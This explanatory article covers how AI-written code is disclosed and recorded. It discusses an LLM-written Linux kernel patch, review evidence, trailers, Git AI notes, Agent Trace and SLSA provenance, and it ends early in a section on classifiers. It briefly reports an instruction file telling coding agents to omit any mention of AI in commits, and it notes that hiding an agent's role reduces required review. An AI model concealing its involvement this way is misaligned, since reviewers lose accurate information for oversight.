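# Tracking which code an AI wrote, and whether human review depends on it

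## Why would a reviewer want to know that an AI wrote the code?

Companies and volunteer open-source projects rely on code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of that program. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good share of the code that reviewers read, and a growing number of projects ask contributors to declare LLM-written code. Such a declaration is a form of provenance, a record of which people and AI tools produced a piece of code and by what steps. Developers disagree about whether a reviewer needs this record.

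Much of the disagreement goes back to one small change in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In March 2025 the developer Sasha Levin posted a patch, *tracing: Use hashtable.h for event_hash*, that added seven lines and deleted twelve. In the code that traces what a running kernel is doing, it replaced a hand-built hash table (a structure for looking items up quickly) with the kernel's standard one. Steven Rostedt, who maintains that code, called the patch "mostly a clean up" and accepted it, and it was released in Linux 6.15. In June Levin told a conference audience that an LLM had written the whole patch, including the description, and that he had reviewed and tested it. Rostedt learned this from *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), a report on the talk published by LWN, a news site that covers the kernel.

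The same day, a reader of the article spotted a flaw. The old table had been marked "__read_mostly", but the new one was not, and the removal wasn't mentioned in the patch description. The marking affects a program's speed but not its results. Processor cores keep copies of memory in small blocks called cache lines. When one core writes to any variable in a block, the others have to fetch the whole block again, even if they only need a neighbouring variable that hasn't changed. "__read_mostly" places rarely changing variables together, away from the ones that change often. Chamberlain (2020) added advice to the kernel source to reserve the marking for data in frequently executed code. Dumazet (2015) had already added a version of the standard hash table with the marking built in, but the model did not use it.

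In *ReviewGPT*, a comment posted as nevets (2025), Rostedt explained that he missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch, and it was "not something that he would have lightly removed without mentioning it". He thought the removal was probably harmless, since the table is only used for trace output, where speed is not critical, but that it should have been a separate patch. In the same discussion, he called the marking a red herring and said the real issue was transparency.

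### What review is for

Developers store a program's history as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes with a message describing it. On platforms such as GitHub, a contributor groups commits into a pull request, a proposal that others can read and comment on. Kernel developers email patches for review instead. Reviewers ask for revisions, the author makes them, and a maintainer, who has authority over that part of the project, accepts or rejects the change. Rostedt was both reviewer and maintainer, which is common in the kernel.

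The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code. Today's reviews developed from code inspections, which were formal meetings with assigned roles. They are less formal and leave it far more to each reviewer to decide how closely to examine the code.

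Kernel patches also carry a sign-off, a line at the end of the message that begins "Signed-off-by". The person signing off certifies one of three things under the Developer's Certificate of Origin: that they wrote at least part of the change and may submit it under the project's licence, that the change builds on work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who made the same certification. Signing off is therefore not a claim of authorship. Levin's merged commit has two sign-offs, his and Rostedt's, and nothing in it indicates that a model was used.

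Review can be a mere formality. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests. Meaningful review here means review by a person with the information, time and authority to find a defect and stop the change. Reviewers often lack the time. Newman and colleagues also surveyed developers at a large software company, and 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, while 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. An AI label, meaning any sign to the reviewer that AI wrote or helped write the code, can supply only the information. Rostedt had the authority to refuse Levin's patch and could see the deleted marking on his screen, but he did not know that AI had written the patch.

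Whether an AI wrote the code is rarely as clear as it was for Levin's patch. Code can be AI-assisted, meaning a person wrote it with some help, or AI-authored, meaning an AI produced a substantial part of it, and Levin's patch is at the far AI-authored end of that range. The examples in a draft kernel guideline that Levin (2025) discussed on the mailing list fall in between. In one, ChatGPT generated one new function in a patch, and in another, Gemini generated a file that a person then cleaned up by hand. Levin raised a case near the AI-assisted end in the thread under *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (Gilbert, 2025). He asked whether he should credit a conventional code checker that suggests a corrected line, and whether the answer changes if the checker applies the correction itself. Rostedt proposed that contributors must disclose if AI "creates any algorithm for you". A reviewer learns little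 from a yes-or-no disclosure if "yes" covers both an autocompleted variable name and a whole patch.

### The argument for a label

Rostedt's complaint contains an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. Reviewers infer from the author how much care went into a change and which parts of it are deliberate.
2. When a model wrote the change, that inference fails.
3. A label lets the reviewer correct for the failure.
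4. So meaningful review needs the label.

Each step makes a factual claim, and the evidence for them is uneven.

If reviewers infer how carefully code was written from who wrote it, that should affect how they review and, if it matters for quality, what they catch. The evidence for the effect on how they review is fairly good. Newman and colleagues' interviewees set the depth of a review by the author's past work, seniority and expertise. One used to go easier on colleagues whose code typically worked, and now felt that every pull request needed the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey about reviewing other people's code in the Rust programming language, complicates the picture. Respondents who varied their level of review by contributor were less likely to skip review altogether (19% of cases, against 37% among those who treated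 everyone alike) and more likely to skim.

It is less clear whether knowing the author's name changes what reviewers catch. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed six Java patches, and varied whether the author was presented as a senior developer at $100 an hour or a junior one at $40. The students looked more at the changed methods when the author was labelled senior. But they accepted 54% of the "senior" patches and 57% of the "junior" ones, and judged 68% and 65% correctly, differences well within chance. These results may not apply to a maintainer who has known a contributor for over a decade, since the students were reviewing strangers.

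The inference fails with AI only if model-written changes go wrong in ways that the submitter's record does not predict, even after the submitter has checked them. The commenter excors (2025) explained in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?* that reviewers have learned over years to look for the mistakes people make in good faith, and that an LLM makes different ones, such as a professional-looking, well-documented patch that calls functions which do not exist. Spinellis (2026) adds in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that an experienced reviewer can often catch a human slip by thinking differently from the author, while a model's output looks plausible even when it is faulty. Reviewers' impressions are consistent with this. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% said they met subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said less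 often. For meeting authors who could not explain or justify a change, the figures were 49% and 26%. The survey recorded recollections and did not count defects.

Levin's patch is an awkward example of the failure. Levin wrote the kernel's standard hash table, read the model's patch with that knowledge, and missed the deletion too. He had also made the same deletion himself in October 2012, long before an LLM could have written the patch. *tracing output: use new hashtable implementation* (Levin, 2012) proposed the same conversion of the same table, and Rostedt was among the many people copied in. That patch also dropped "__read_mostly", and its two-sentence description did not mention the change either. Levin had a better excuse then, because the version of the table with the marking built in did not yet exist. Still, Rostedt was wrong to believe that Levin would not remove the marking without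 mentioning it.

To test whether a label corrects the problem, researchers would have to show the same faulty changes to some reviewers with the label and to others without it, then count the faults each group finds. They would also have to include unlabelled changes, in case reviewers who read AI code more closely read other code less closely. Rostedt's testimony can't replace this test, because he gave it after others had pointed out the mistake to him. He told the mailing list in July 2025 that if he had known an LLM wrote the patch, he would have examined it "a little more thoroughly" and found the mistake. The LWN reader who found it did know that an LLM wrote the patch. But Levin had just presented the patch as a good example of what LLMs can do, which gave the reader a motive to look for faults that few reviewers have when they review a clean-up.

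Some developers say they read code differently when they know AI wrote it. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues checks every conditional when a human wrote the code. Another, when told that AI did the whole thing, starts to ask whether the change is the right one at all. A third does not find the disclosures useful in practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower trust for 64.9% of surveyed reviewers, but lower trust does not necessarily lead reviewers to find more problems. Experiments on labels are needed to settle whether it does.

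The conclusion that meaningful review *needs* a label is stronger than the preceding argument supports, because several other things might have worked in Rostedt's case. He thought at the time that the patch looked like the work of some script, and considered asking Levin whether it came from a new tool. One email would have settled it. A description that listed every change in behaviour would have exposed the deletion regardless of who wrote the code. Reading everyone's patches as closely as an intern's would have exposed it too, but few maintainers have the time.

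### Three uses of provenance

In the debate that followed, kernel developers raised two reasons to record AI use besides guiding a reviewer's attention, and neither depends on the argument above. Corbet (2025) summarised the debate that August in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*.

If the record is meant to direct a reviewer's attention, it has to reach the reviewer before the change is merged and affect how they review it. It can be discarded afterward. Jakub Kicinski argued that information about tools was "only relevant during the review" and that putting it in the permanent history was free advertising. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches.

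To help developers find AI-written code later, a record must be permanent, searchable and close to complete, but nobody has to read it at review time. David Alan Gilbert, who proposed a "Generated-by" tag for the kernel, said that if a tool turned out to be bad at one type of check, the tag would let developers track down everything it had contributed. Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in a tool's bugs, and Laurent Pinchart had copyright claims in mind. Kees Cook at first saw no benefit in a standard tag, but changed his mind because it would help developers find code later. Without such a tag, the reader who found the flaw in Levin's patch had no way to list other LLM-written commits from the kernel's history, and he asked others to post any they knew of.

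Holding someone responsible for a patch requires a person's name, which the sign-off already supplies. As Levin put it, "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Al Viro's condition was that somebody must be able to answer questions about a patch, whatever its origin, and Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. An AI label adds less to accountability. Gilbert hoped that having to record the use of AI would push contributors to acknowledge it and check the output, but that concerns authors' habits more than accountability. Accountability worked without a label in the Levin case, where the commit named two people and both answered for it in public within days. The kernel project has since made disclosure a requirement anyway.

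### Judging the code alone

Some developers see no reason for a reviewer to know. One LWN commenter wrote that the patch's correctness is what matters in the end, that review exists to check it, and that nobody discloses which editor they used. rgb (2025), in *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, argued that the human author is responsible and is "the point of trust", and that the tools behind a patch matter no more than the school its author went to. On this view, Rostedt's mistake was to rely on Levin's name instead of reading the line, and a label would only lead reviewers to rely on the label instead.

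A field experiment at Google gives the view some support. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, withheld the author's name in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers. Google's *Using research to make code review more equitable* reports that review times and quality appeared consistent with and without the name. Reviewers could often guess the author, though, which weakens the evidence. The hidden authors were also colleagues, so the experiment bears on whether a reviewer must know *which* person wrote the code, but provides little evidence about code that no person wrote.

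In reply, excors argued that review is fallible, so the source of a patch does matter. No project would keep accepting patches from "Jia Tan", the name behind a backdoor aimed at the OpenSSH login software, just because reviewers promised to read them carefully. Rostedt pointed to existing practice. When he submits a change made with Coccinelle, a tool that rewrites C code by rule, he says so and includes the script so that others can check whether he got it right. A note that says only "an AI wrote this" gives reviewers nothing like that to check.

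Everything wrong with Levin's patch was visible in the patch, so the content-only view would be right if reviewers had unlimited attention. But their attention is limited, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes from earlier research, and the size and spread of a change already affect how many defects they find. Reviewers use cues to decide which code to check most closely, and AI authorship would have to be a useful addition to those cues. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing the output of coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves) altogether, because reviewers approve what looks right and passes its tests. If that is correct, labeling code as AI-written would not solve the attention problem, though a project would still want to be able to find the code later and know whom to ask about it.

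## How is AI authorship recorded in a code repository?

Levin's merged patch had two sign-offs but no record of the model. Contributors and their tools can record AI use in the text that introduces a change, in a commit's message, in the name of the account that made the commit, or in a separate list of line numbers. The list of line numbers is by far the most precise of these records, but it is also the one reviewers are least likely to see.

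### A sentence in the description

The simplest record is a sentence such as "I used Claude for the tests" in the description of a pull request. The contributor chooses the wording and level of detail, and the sentence usually covers the change as a whole. Reviewers are unlikely to miss it, because the description is at the top of the page they open.

Some contributors attach much more than a sentence to their pull requests. In *Agent Trace* (2026), a short note on a personal website, a developer describes telling a coding agent to write a transcript of each session and attach it to its pull requests. Reviewers can then see the instructions behind the code, but they have a long document to read.

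The hosting platform, though, stores the pull request description outside Git, the version-control system most projects use for their history. Anyone who copies a Git repository gets every commit but none of the pull request pages. A developer who later searches the history will not find the sentence unless someone has copied it into a commit message.

### Trailers

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that consists of a keyword, such as "Signed-off-by", a colon and a value. Every copy of the repository contains the trailers, and Git can list them by keyword. A kernel reviewer sees them in the emailed patch, while a reviewer on GitHub has to open the commit message. A trailer applies to the whole commit, so on a 400-line commit it does not show whether AI wrote four of the lines or all of them.

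The common keywords differ in meaning. "Generated-by", which Gilbert proposed for the kernel, suggests that a tool produced the code. "Assisted-by", which the kernel adopted, does not specify how much the tool did. "Co-authored-by" began on GitHub as a way to credit a second person, and some AI tools now use it to list themselves. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, guidance from a foundation that hosts many open-source projects, reserves that keyword for people. It treats a person who selects, edits and reviews an AI-drafted function as its author. A search for co-authors may therefore return only people in one project and several products in another.

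In *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), Spinellis proposes a much fuller set of headers that record the tool, the model, a summary of the task, the prompts and responses, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the AI's role. The role could help a reviewer most because it distinguishes "code-generation" from "explanation" or "code-review", which a yes-or-no disclosure does not. The drawback is length, as Spinellis's example uses nine headers to document a change that widened the space under a title.

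Editors and agents can add a trailer automatically so that the contributor doesn't have to remember it, but the trailer may be false. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, listed the AI assistant Copilot as a co-author without permission or notice. One user feared that developers would appear to be using an AI their employer had not approved. Microsoft switched the feature off by default again, but commits made in the meantime kept the trailer. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue filed at the mobile-telephone standards body 3GPP, is a request to remove the trailer from one commit. Such corrections are disruptive because editing an old commit message changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it.

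Other people tell their coding agents not to add the trailer. *Git & PR Workflow Standards*, one such instruction file, forbids any mention of Claude, Anthropic or AI generation in commits and pull requests.

A trailer can also disappear when someone squashes commits, which means combining several into one with a new message. They may delete the trailer while editing that message. If the trailer survives, it can still end up in the middle of the combined text, where Git no longer recognises it as a trailer. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* gives a script that collects Assisted-by trailers for an attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement about how software was produced. The script relies on Git's own trailer search, so it would miss a trailer in the middle of the message.

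### The kernel's checker and the kernel's tag

A convention also needs tools that accept it. The documentation patch that Levin posted in December 2025 asks kernel contributors for a line in this form, where the optional tools are conventional code analysers:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

Kernel contributors commonly check their patches for style errors with a script called checkpatch before sending them. In March 2026 Bart Van Assche ran it on a patch with the line "Assisted-by: Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro" and posted the result to the mailing list. The script printed a warning about a non-standard signature and an error about an unrecognised email address, because it treated any keyword ending in "by:" as a signature and checked for a person's name and address after it. A contributor who used AI could avoid both messages by leaving the line out. Haghdoost (2026), in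 *[PATCH] checkpatch*, pointed out that no contributor could satisfy both the documentation and the checker.

At least seven people wrote a fix between 2 March and 30 April. Hellström (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch*, was the first. Haghdoost was the last, and got the reply "nack. Already done." The checker's maintainer had already approved the fix by Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, but Haghdoost's copy of the kernel did not include it. Levin's fix recognises the keyword, skips the email test, and warns if the value does not have the agent-and-model form.

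The fixes differed on whether a correct line can have a space in the agent's name. Wentland (2026), in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, listed a name with a space among the valid examples. Levin's pattern allows no space, so it would produce a warning for "GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6", the tag that Hung, in *[PATCH] checkpatch*, had put on yet another fix. Brown reported in *linux-next* that Wentland's and Levin's fixes had conflicted while he was merging changes meant for a coming release. Corbet, who had accepted Wentland's, offered to drop it in favour of Levin's.

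The checker tests the form of the line but not its content. Balaji (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch* wrote "claude-4.6-sonnet" where Hung wrote "claude-sonnet-4.6", apparently for the same model. A developer who searches for that model's contributions under one spelling will miss those recorded under the other.

### Accounts for coding agents

Some coding agents run on a company's servers and commit under their own names. Git stores an author's name and email address with each commit, so a reviewer sees the agent's name beside its work. The name also appears in "git blame", which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. As long as the person and the agent commit separately, the record correctly identifies which of them last changed each line, and nobody has to remember to disclose that an agent was used.

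An agent that works inside a person's editor often leaves the commit to that person, so the account on the commit doesn't show that an agent was involved. Software that looks for agent accounts needs a list of their names, and it can't tell an unlisted agent from any other contributor. Git AI's *Changelog*, written by the attribution tool's developers, describes matching known email addresses and usernames, such as "kimi-code[bot]", to AI products.

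Squashing makes this record coarser. On GitHub, the squashed commit's author is normally whoever opened the pull request, and the other authors are listed in "Co-authored-by" trailers, which the person merging can delete.

### Line-level records

When a person and an agent write code together in an editor, only the editor or the agent has data on who wrote each line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a specification for recording that data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 and asked for comments. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in a software consultancy's guide to new technology, rated the specification "Assess", meaning worth exploring, and noted early interest from teams.

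An Agent Trace record has four levels:

- The record as a whole has a version, an identifier and a time. It can also name the tool and the revision, meaning the commit that the line numbers refer to.
- Each file has a path and a list of conversations with an AI.
- Each conversation can have a link to its text and a contributor, and has a list of line ranges.
- Each range has a first and last line. It can also have a contributor of its own and a hash, a short code computed from the text of those lines.

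The contributor is recorded as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The model's name follows a fixed convention, such as "openai/gpt-4o", which avoids the kernel's spelling problem.

To find out who wrote a line, a tool runs blame to get the commit that last changed it, fetches the record for that commit, and looks for a range that contains the line. The hash helps track code that has moved, because it still matches if the same text appears elsewhere. It stops matching once someone edits the text, and because the specification does not tell tools to ignore spacing, changing the indentation can also break the match.

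The specification is an early version and has gaps. The revision is optional, but the line numbers can't be interpreted without it. The formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", while the sample records use "0.1.0", so a strict checker would reject them. Cursor lets each tool decide how to store records and doesn't specify what happens when developers rewrite or merge commits. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps its records in the user's home folder and shares data about them through Git.

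Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, is a working system that handles recording, storage and lookup. It does not try to detect AI code from its style. The agents report their own edits, which works as follows:

1. Before an agent edits a file, Git AI takes a snapshot and credits any changes since the last one to the person.
2. After the edit, it takes another snapshot and credits the new changes to the agent.
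3. When someone commits, it turns the snapshots into a list of files, agent sessions and line ranges. It adds the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session.
4. It attaches this list to the commit as a Git note, a piece of text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it.

To look up a line, Git AI also starts from blame. It reads the note on the commit that blame returns, checks whether the note lists the line, and if so prints the agent's name instead of the person's.

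The record depends on agents reporting their edits correctly. According to the changelog, Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed how they describe their edits, and the changes "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated to handle them. Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*, an early list, shows no support for code that a person accepts from autocomplete, so step 1 would have credited that code to the person. Conversely, if an agent runs a command that generates a database script, Git AI credits the script to the agent, although a conventional program wrote it.

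Reviewers need extra software to see any of this. Git AI's *CLI Reference* describes a command that prints a change with an agent's or a person's name, or "[no-data]", after each line, and there are plug-ins for code editors. The ordinary review page doesn't show this information, and when Git AI announced version 1.0, it asked employees of GitHub and its competitors to help add it. The tool's main selling point is that it measures how much AI code a company keeps, and at what cost. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show the return on investment from Codex, its coding agent.

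Notes are also easily lost. By default, Git does not copy them between repositories or carry them over when someone rewrites a commit, according to the guide *using git notes for ai context*. Git AI copies notes automatically and carries them over during squashes, rebases (which replay commits on top of newer code) and most other operations. But GitHub's squash button runs on GitHub's servers, where Git AI is not installed, so a project has to add an automated step to carry the notes over. Renaming a file with Git's own command still loses the record, according to Git AI's table of limitations. In June 2026, Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* reported that squashes, rebases and pull requests from copied repositories had "dropped or misattributed" notes for several teams, and that Git AI had fixed the causes. In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, developers'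 updates to the notes collided and some were lost, so Git AI now offers a separate database.

As an alternative to trailers, Spinellis suggests keeping the AI headers in Git notes under the name "ai". Git AI uses the same name for its notes, and Git allows only one note per commit under each name, so the two conventions can conflict.

### One function, five records

Suppose Ana asks an agent for a function that calculates late fees. The agent writes 40 lines in a new file, which go into a first commit. Ana rewrites lines 13 to 22 in a second commit and opens a pull request. Ben approves it and presses the squash button, which puts one combined commit on the main branch. A month later, Ben runs a formatter, a program that standardises layout, and it changes the indentation of all 40 lines.

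Someone who looks up the function at each stage, using blame where the method depends on it, finds the following:

| Record | During review | After the squash | After the reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the description | AI helped with the change | The same, but only on the pull request page | Blame leads to Ben's formatting change, which does not mention AI |
| Trailer | The first commit is AI-assisted, the second is not | One trailer for all 40 lines, or none if Ben deleted it | Blame leads to a commit without a trailer |
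| Agent account | 30 lines by the agent, 10 by Ana | 40 lines by Ana, with the agent perhaps as co-author | 40 lines by Ben |
| Agent Trace | 30 lines "ai"; 10 lines "mixed", "human" or without a record, depending on the tool | Nothing, unless the tool writes a new record | Nothing, unless the tool writes a new record |
| Git AI | 30 lines by the agent, 10 by Ana | The same if the project added the automated step; otherwise 40 by Ana | The same if the record survived the squash and Ben's computer runs Git AI; otherwise 40 by Ben |

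If everything works, the note on the squashed commit lists the agent's session with the lines "1-12,23-40". If the note is missing, Git AI's blame command shows the ordinary author instead, so the AI's code looks like human code. Git AI's statistics count lines of unknown origin separately, but other software may not. For example, *tracevault_core/gitai.rs*, which another tool uses to read Git AI's notes, counts as human every added line that the note does not list.

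Developers can trace lines back through the reformatting by telling blame to ignore changes in spacing or by giving it a list of formatting commits to skip. Either option would lead back to the squashed commit in this example, though lines are harder to trace when a formatter splits and joins them. Neither option can separate Ana's lines from the agent's once the squash has combined them.

Even a perfect record would leave some lines without a single author. Suppose an agent wrote a line that charges a fee when a payment is more than 30 days late, and Ana changed "more than" to "at least" by adding one character. Git AI's early list of limitations says that any human edit makes a line human, so the line would now be attributed to Ana. If an agent later renamed a variable in it, the line would be attributed to the agent. Agent Trace allows the label "mixed", which is accurate but does not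 distinguish a one-character fix from a nearly complete rewrite. Git AI's categories have also changed. *git-ai*, a copy of the project's introductory page, shows a commit summary that attributes 6% of the code to the person, 92% to AI and 2% to "mixed". The current command reference classifies every added line as human, AI or unknown.

The useful answer depends on who is asking. A reviewer with little time might want to see the 30 lines that Ana didn't change. A developer who knows that the model gets date arithmetic wrong should check all 40, because Ana's ten lines may depend on the agent's mistakes. Someone who needs the fee explained should ask Ana, regardless of the percentages, because she submitted the function.

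Line-level records handle deletions worst, because a deleted line has no number in the new file. Git AI's command for viewing a change labels each deleted line with the name of whoever wrote it, not whoever deleted it. If an agent deletes a safety check that Ana wrote, the reviewer sees Ana's name on the deletion. In Levin's patch, the command would have credited the new hash table to the model, but shown the deleted line containing "__read_mostly" under its human author's name or with no data.

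## Can the record be verified, and can unlabelled AI code be detected?

Most of the records described so far depend on the contributor, or on software the contributor controls, to report AI use correctly. A project could check these reports by asking for signed evidence of how the code was made, or by looking for traces of a model in the code. Signed evidence can show who submitted a change and where a program was built, but not whether someone pasted in a model's output. Detectors recognise some AI code, but they make too many mistakes to establish whether a model wrote a particular piece of code.

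### How signed provenance works

Signed provenance defends against attackers who alter a program between its author and its users. SLSA, a specification for securing that path, gives the SolarWinds attack as an example. Intruders compromised the system that built the company's product and inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the source code.

The evidence usually takes the form of attestations, and the open-source project in-toto defines a common format for them. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a security vendor's documentation, describes three layers. The predicate is the claim itself, such as how a program was built. The statement ties that claim to a particular file or commit, identified by its hash, and names the type of predicate. The envelope holds the signature. For a typical build, the process runs as follows:

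1. A build platform fetches a commit and turns it into a program.
2. It computes the program's hash and writes a statement that this program came from that commit by certain steps.
3. It signs the statement with a private key.
4. A user who downloads the program computes the hash again, checks the signature with the matching public key, and compares the commit and the platform with the expected ones.

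Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived private keys, which people can lose and attackers can steal. A person logs in with an existing account, or a build job presents an identity from its platform. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links this identity to a new key. It also records the signature in a public log, where people can spot signatures made in their name.

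A guest post on SLSA's blog demonstrates the whole process on Fritoto, a joke project whose attestations record whether a program was built on a Friday. In-toto allows a predicate about anything, so this one is valid. It is reliable because the software that signs it can check the date, but that software can't check who wrote the code.

SLSA grades these practices by level. The current version, 1.2, added a track for source code to the existing one for builds, as SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year. SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source* set out the levels:

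| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | The code is in a version-control system |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each new revision |
| 3 | The platform is hardened against tampering during the build | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests |
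| 4 | (no such level) | Two authorised people agree to every change |

The fourth source level explicitly requires human review, since SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. Either the uploader and the reviewer must both be trusted people, or two trusted people must review the change. A change that an agent submits from its own account therefore needs two human reviewers. Only one is needed if a trusted developer submits the agent's code as their own, so hiding the agent's role reduces the review required.

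A project may exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule, but SLSA requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. A program that updates dependencies fits this requirement better than an agent that follows one developer's instructions.

The level guarantees that two people approved the change, but not that they read it. SLSA's list of threats includes reviewers who approve changes without looking and reviewers who are fooled by bad code that looks harmless, and it marks both threats as not currently addressed.

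### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose Ana, from the late-fee example, gets her 40-line function from a chatbot in her browser, pastes it into her editor and adds no trailer. She signs the commit, Ben approves it, and the project meets the top level of both tracks. Anyone can then verify the following:

| Signer | What the valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Ana | The holder of Ana's key signed exactly this commit |
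| The hosting platform | Ana's account submitted the change, Ben's account approved it, and the project's rules were in force |
| The build platform | The released program came from that commit by the stated steps |

All of this would also be true if Ana had written the function herself. SLSA does prevent one kind of false authorship. Anyone can type another person's name into a Git commit, so from source level 2 up, the platform attributes changes only to accounts that have logged in. Ana therefore can't pass her commit off as Ben's, but the attribution doesn't show where she got the text.

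Other people can sometimes check a claim about a build by repeating the build and comparing the results. The TODO Group (2026), a network for the offices that manage open source inside companies, points out that this generally fails for AI, because the same prompt can produce different code each time. A saved prompt is therefore weaker evidence than the Coccinelle scripts Rostedt attaches to his kernel patches, because others can run those scripts to get the same change.

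A signature is more useful for showing that a model *did* write something. A company that runs a coding agent on its own servers could sign a statement that the agent wrote a given text, much as a hosted build platform does at build level 2. Existing tools mostly work on the developer's side. Patchwork, for example, can write an in-toto attestation about the agent's session after each commit, using a hook that the developer installs. The feature was off by default in version 0.6.9, and a developer who wants no record can leave it off.

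Even if every AI company signed its models' output, a missing signature would not show that a person wrote the code. A programmer could run an open-weight model on their own computer, or retype AI-written code from their phone. Someone would have to watch the programmer work to rule that out.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for products that use that library. If SBOMs also recorded AI authorship, they might allow the same kind of search for AI code, which Gilbert wanted for the kernel. Buyers are also asking for more detail in SBOMs. TechInformed reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations raised the recommended minimum from seven fields to 17 in 2026, though the guidance has no legal force.

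The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX is moving from version 3.0 to 3.1. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate in January but had not announced a final version by early September. In December 2025, CycloneDX 1.7 became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The CycloneDX project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it that December.

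Both formats cover AI, but mainly as a component of the product. Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) describe an extension to SPDX 3.0 that adds 36 fields for datasets, models and their provenance. These fields suit a face-recognition model inside a photo app, but they aren't suited to recording that a model wrote the app's login page, because that model isn't part of the app.

CycloneDX 2.0 is more relevant. It can record which tools a coding agent may call, where the agent needs human approval, and how the finished system behaves, but none of this identifies the code the agent wrote. According to CycloneDX, the format's existing "author" field names the person or organisation responsible for a component. A component is also a very large unit for tracking authorship, since Ana's function might be 40 of the 50,000 lines covered by a single entry.

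### Is there a field for AI authorship?

No established format appears to have a standard field for AI authorship of source code. SLSA 1.2 defines none, and SLSA's two draft tracks concern the build environment and dependencies. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents additions for hardware, safety, services and operations, and updates to the AI fields, but nothing on who wrote the source code. CycloneDX's announcement of version 2.0 doesn't mention such a field either. According to the TODO Group, current mechanisms may not fully capture information such as AI use, the model involved and the level of human review. One of the group's working groups has discussed an "AI bill of materials" to fill the gap, but its scope and terminology are unsettled.

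Anyone who wants a field for AI involvement now has to add one. in-toto maintains a set of vetted predicates for common uses, and people can define their own. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a third-party draft from May, classifies each commit as "human", "ai-assisted" or "ai-autonomous" and can record the human share as a fraction. *AI-MIT License 1.0*, a proposed licence, suggests tagging each file as "fully-generated", "ai-assisted" or "human-authored". The tag's name begins with "SPDX", but the tag is the licence author's own proposal. Someone searching across projects that use different schemes would have to decide whether "ai-autonomous" and "fully-generated" mean the same thing.

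SLSA also lets the hosting platform include properties that a project defines, if their names begin with "ORG_SOURCE_". The platform adds each property when the corresponding rule is in force. A project could create ORG_SOURCE_AI_DISCLOSED and attach it to every change whose author filled in a disclosure form. The signed property would prove that the author had filled in the form.

Attested Delivery's script for collecting AI trailers has the same limit. The build job's signature protects the record from later tampering, which is useful if people will rely on it years later. But the signature confirms only what the trailer contained when the build ran. If the trailer wrongly credits Copilot, as VS Code's did, the signed record will contain the same error. Squashing is a problem here too, because the combined commit has a new hash, so attestations for the original commits don't apply to it.

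A record is more trustworthy when the system that issues it also runs the model. OpenFab, an experimental project presented to TODO Group's members in June 2026, takes a request in plain language, writes a specification, produces the code, runs the checks and signs an attestation. It can require a set number of people to approve the result before merging. Because OpenFab produces the code itself, its record doesn't depend on anyone disclosing that AI wrote the code. But it has no such record for a pull request that a stranger wrote elsewhere.

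### Classifiers and style

Without a trustworthy record, a project might try to recognise AI code from its text alone. Researchers usually collect programs that people wrote, get models to write programs for the same tasks, and train a smaller model, called a classifier, to tell them apart. The classifier scores each new program, and any program that scores above a chosen threshold counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI code but also flags more human code.

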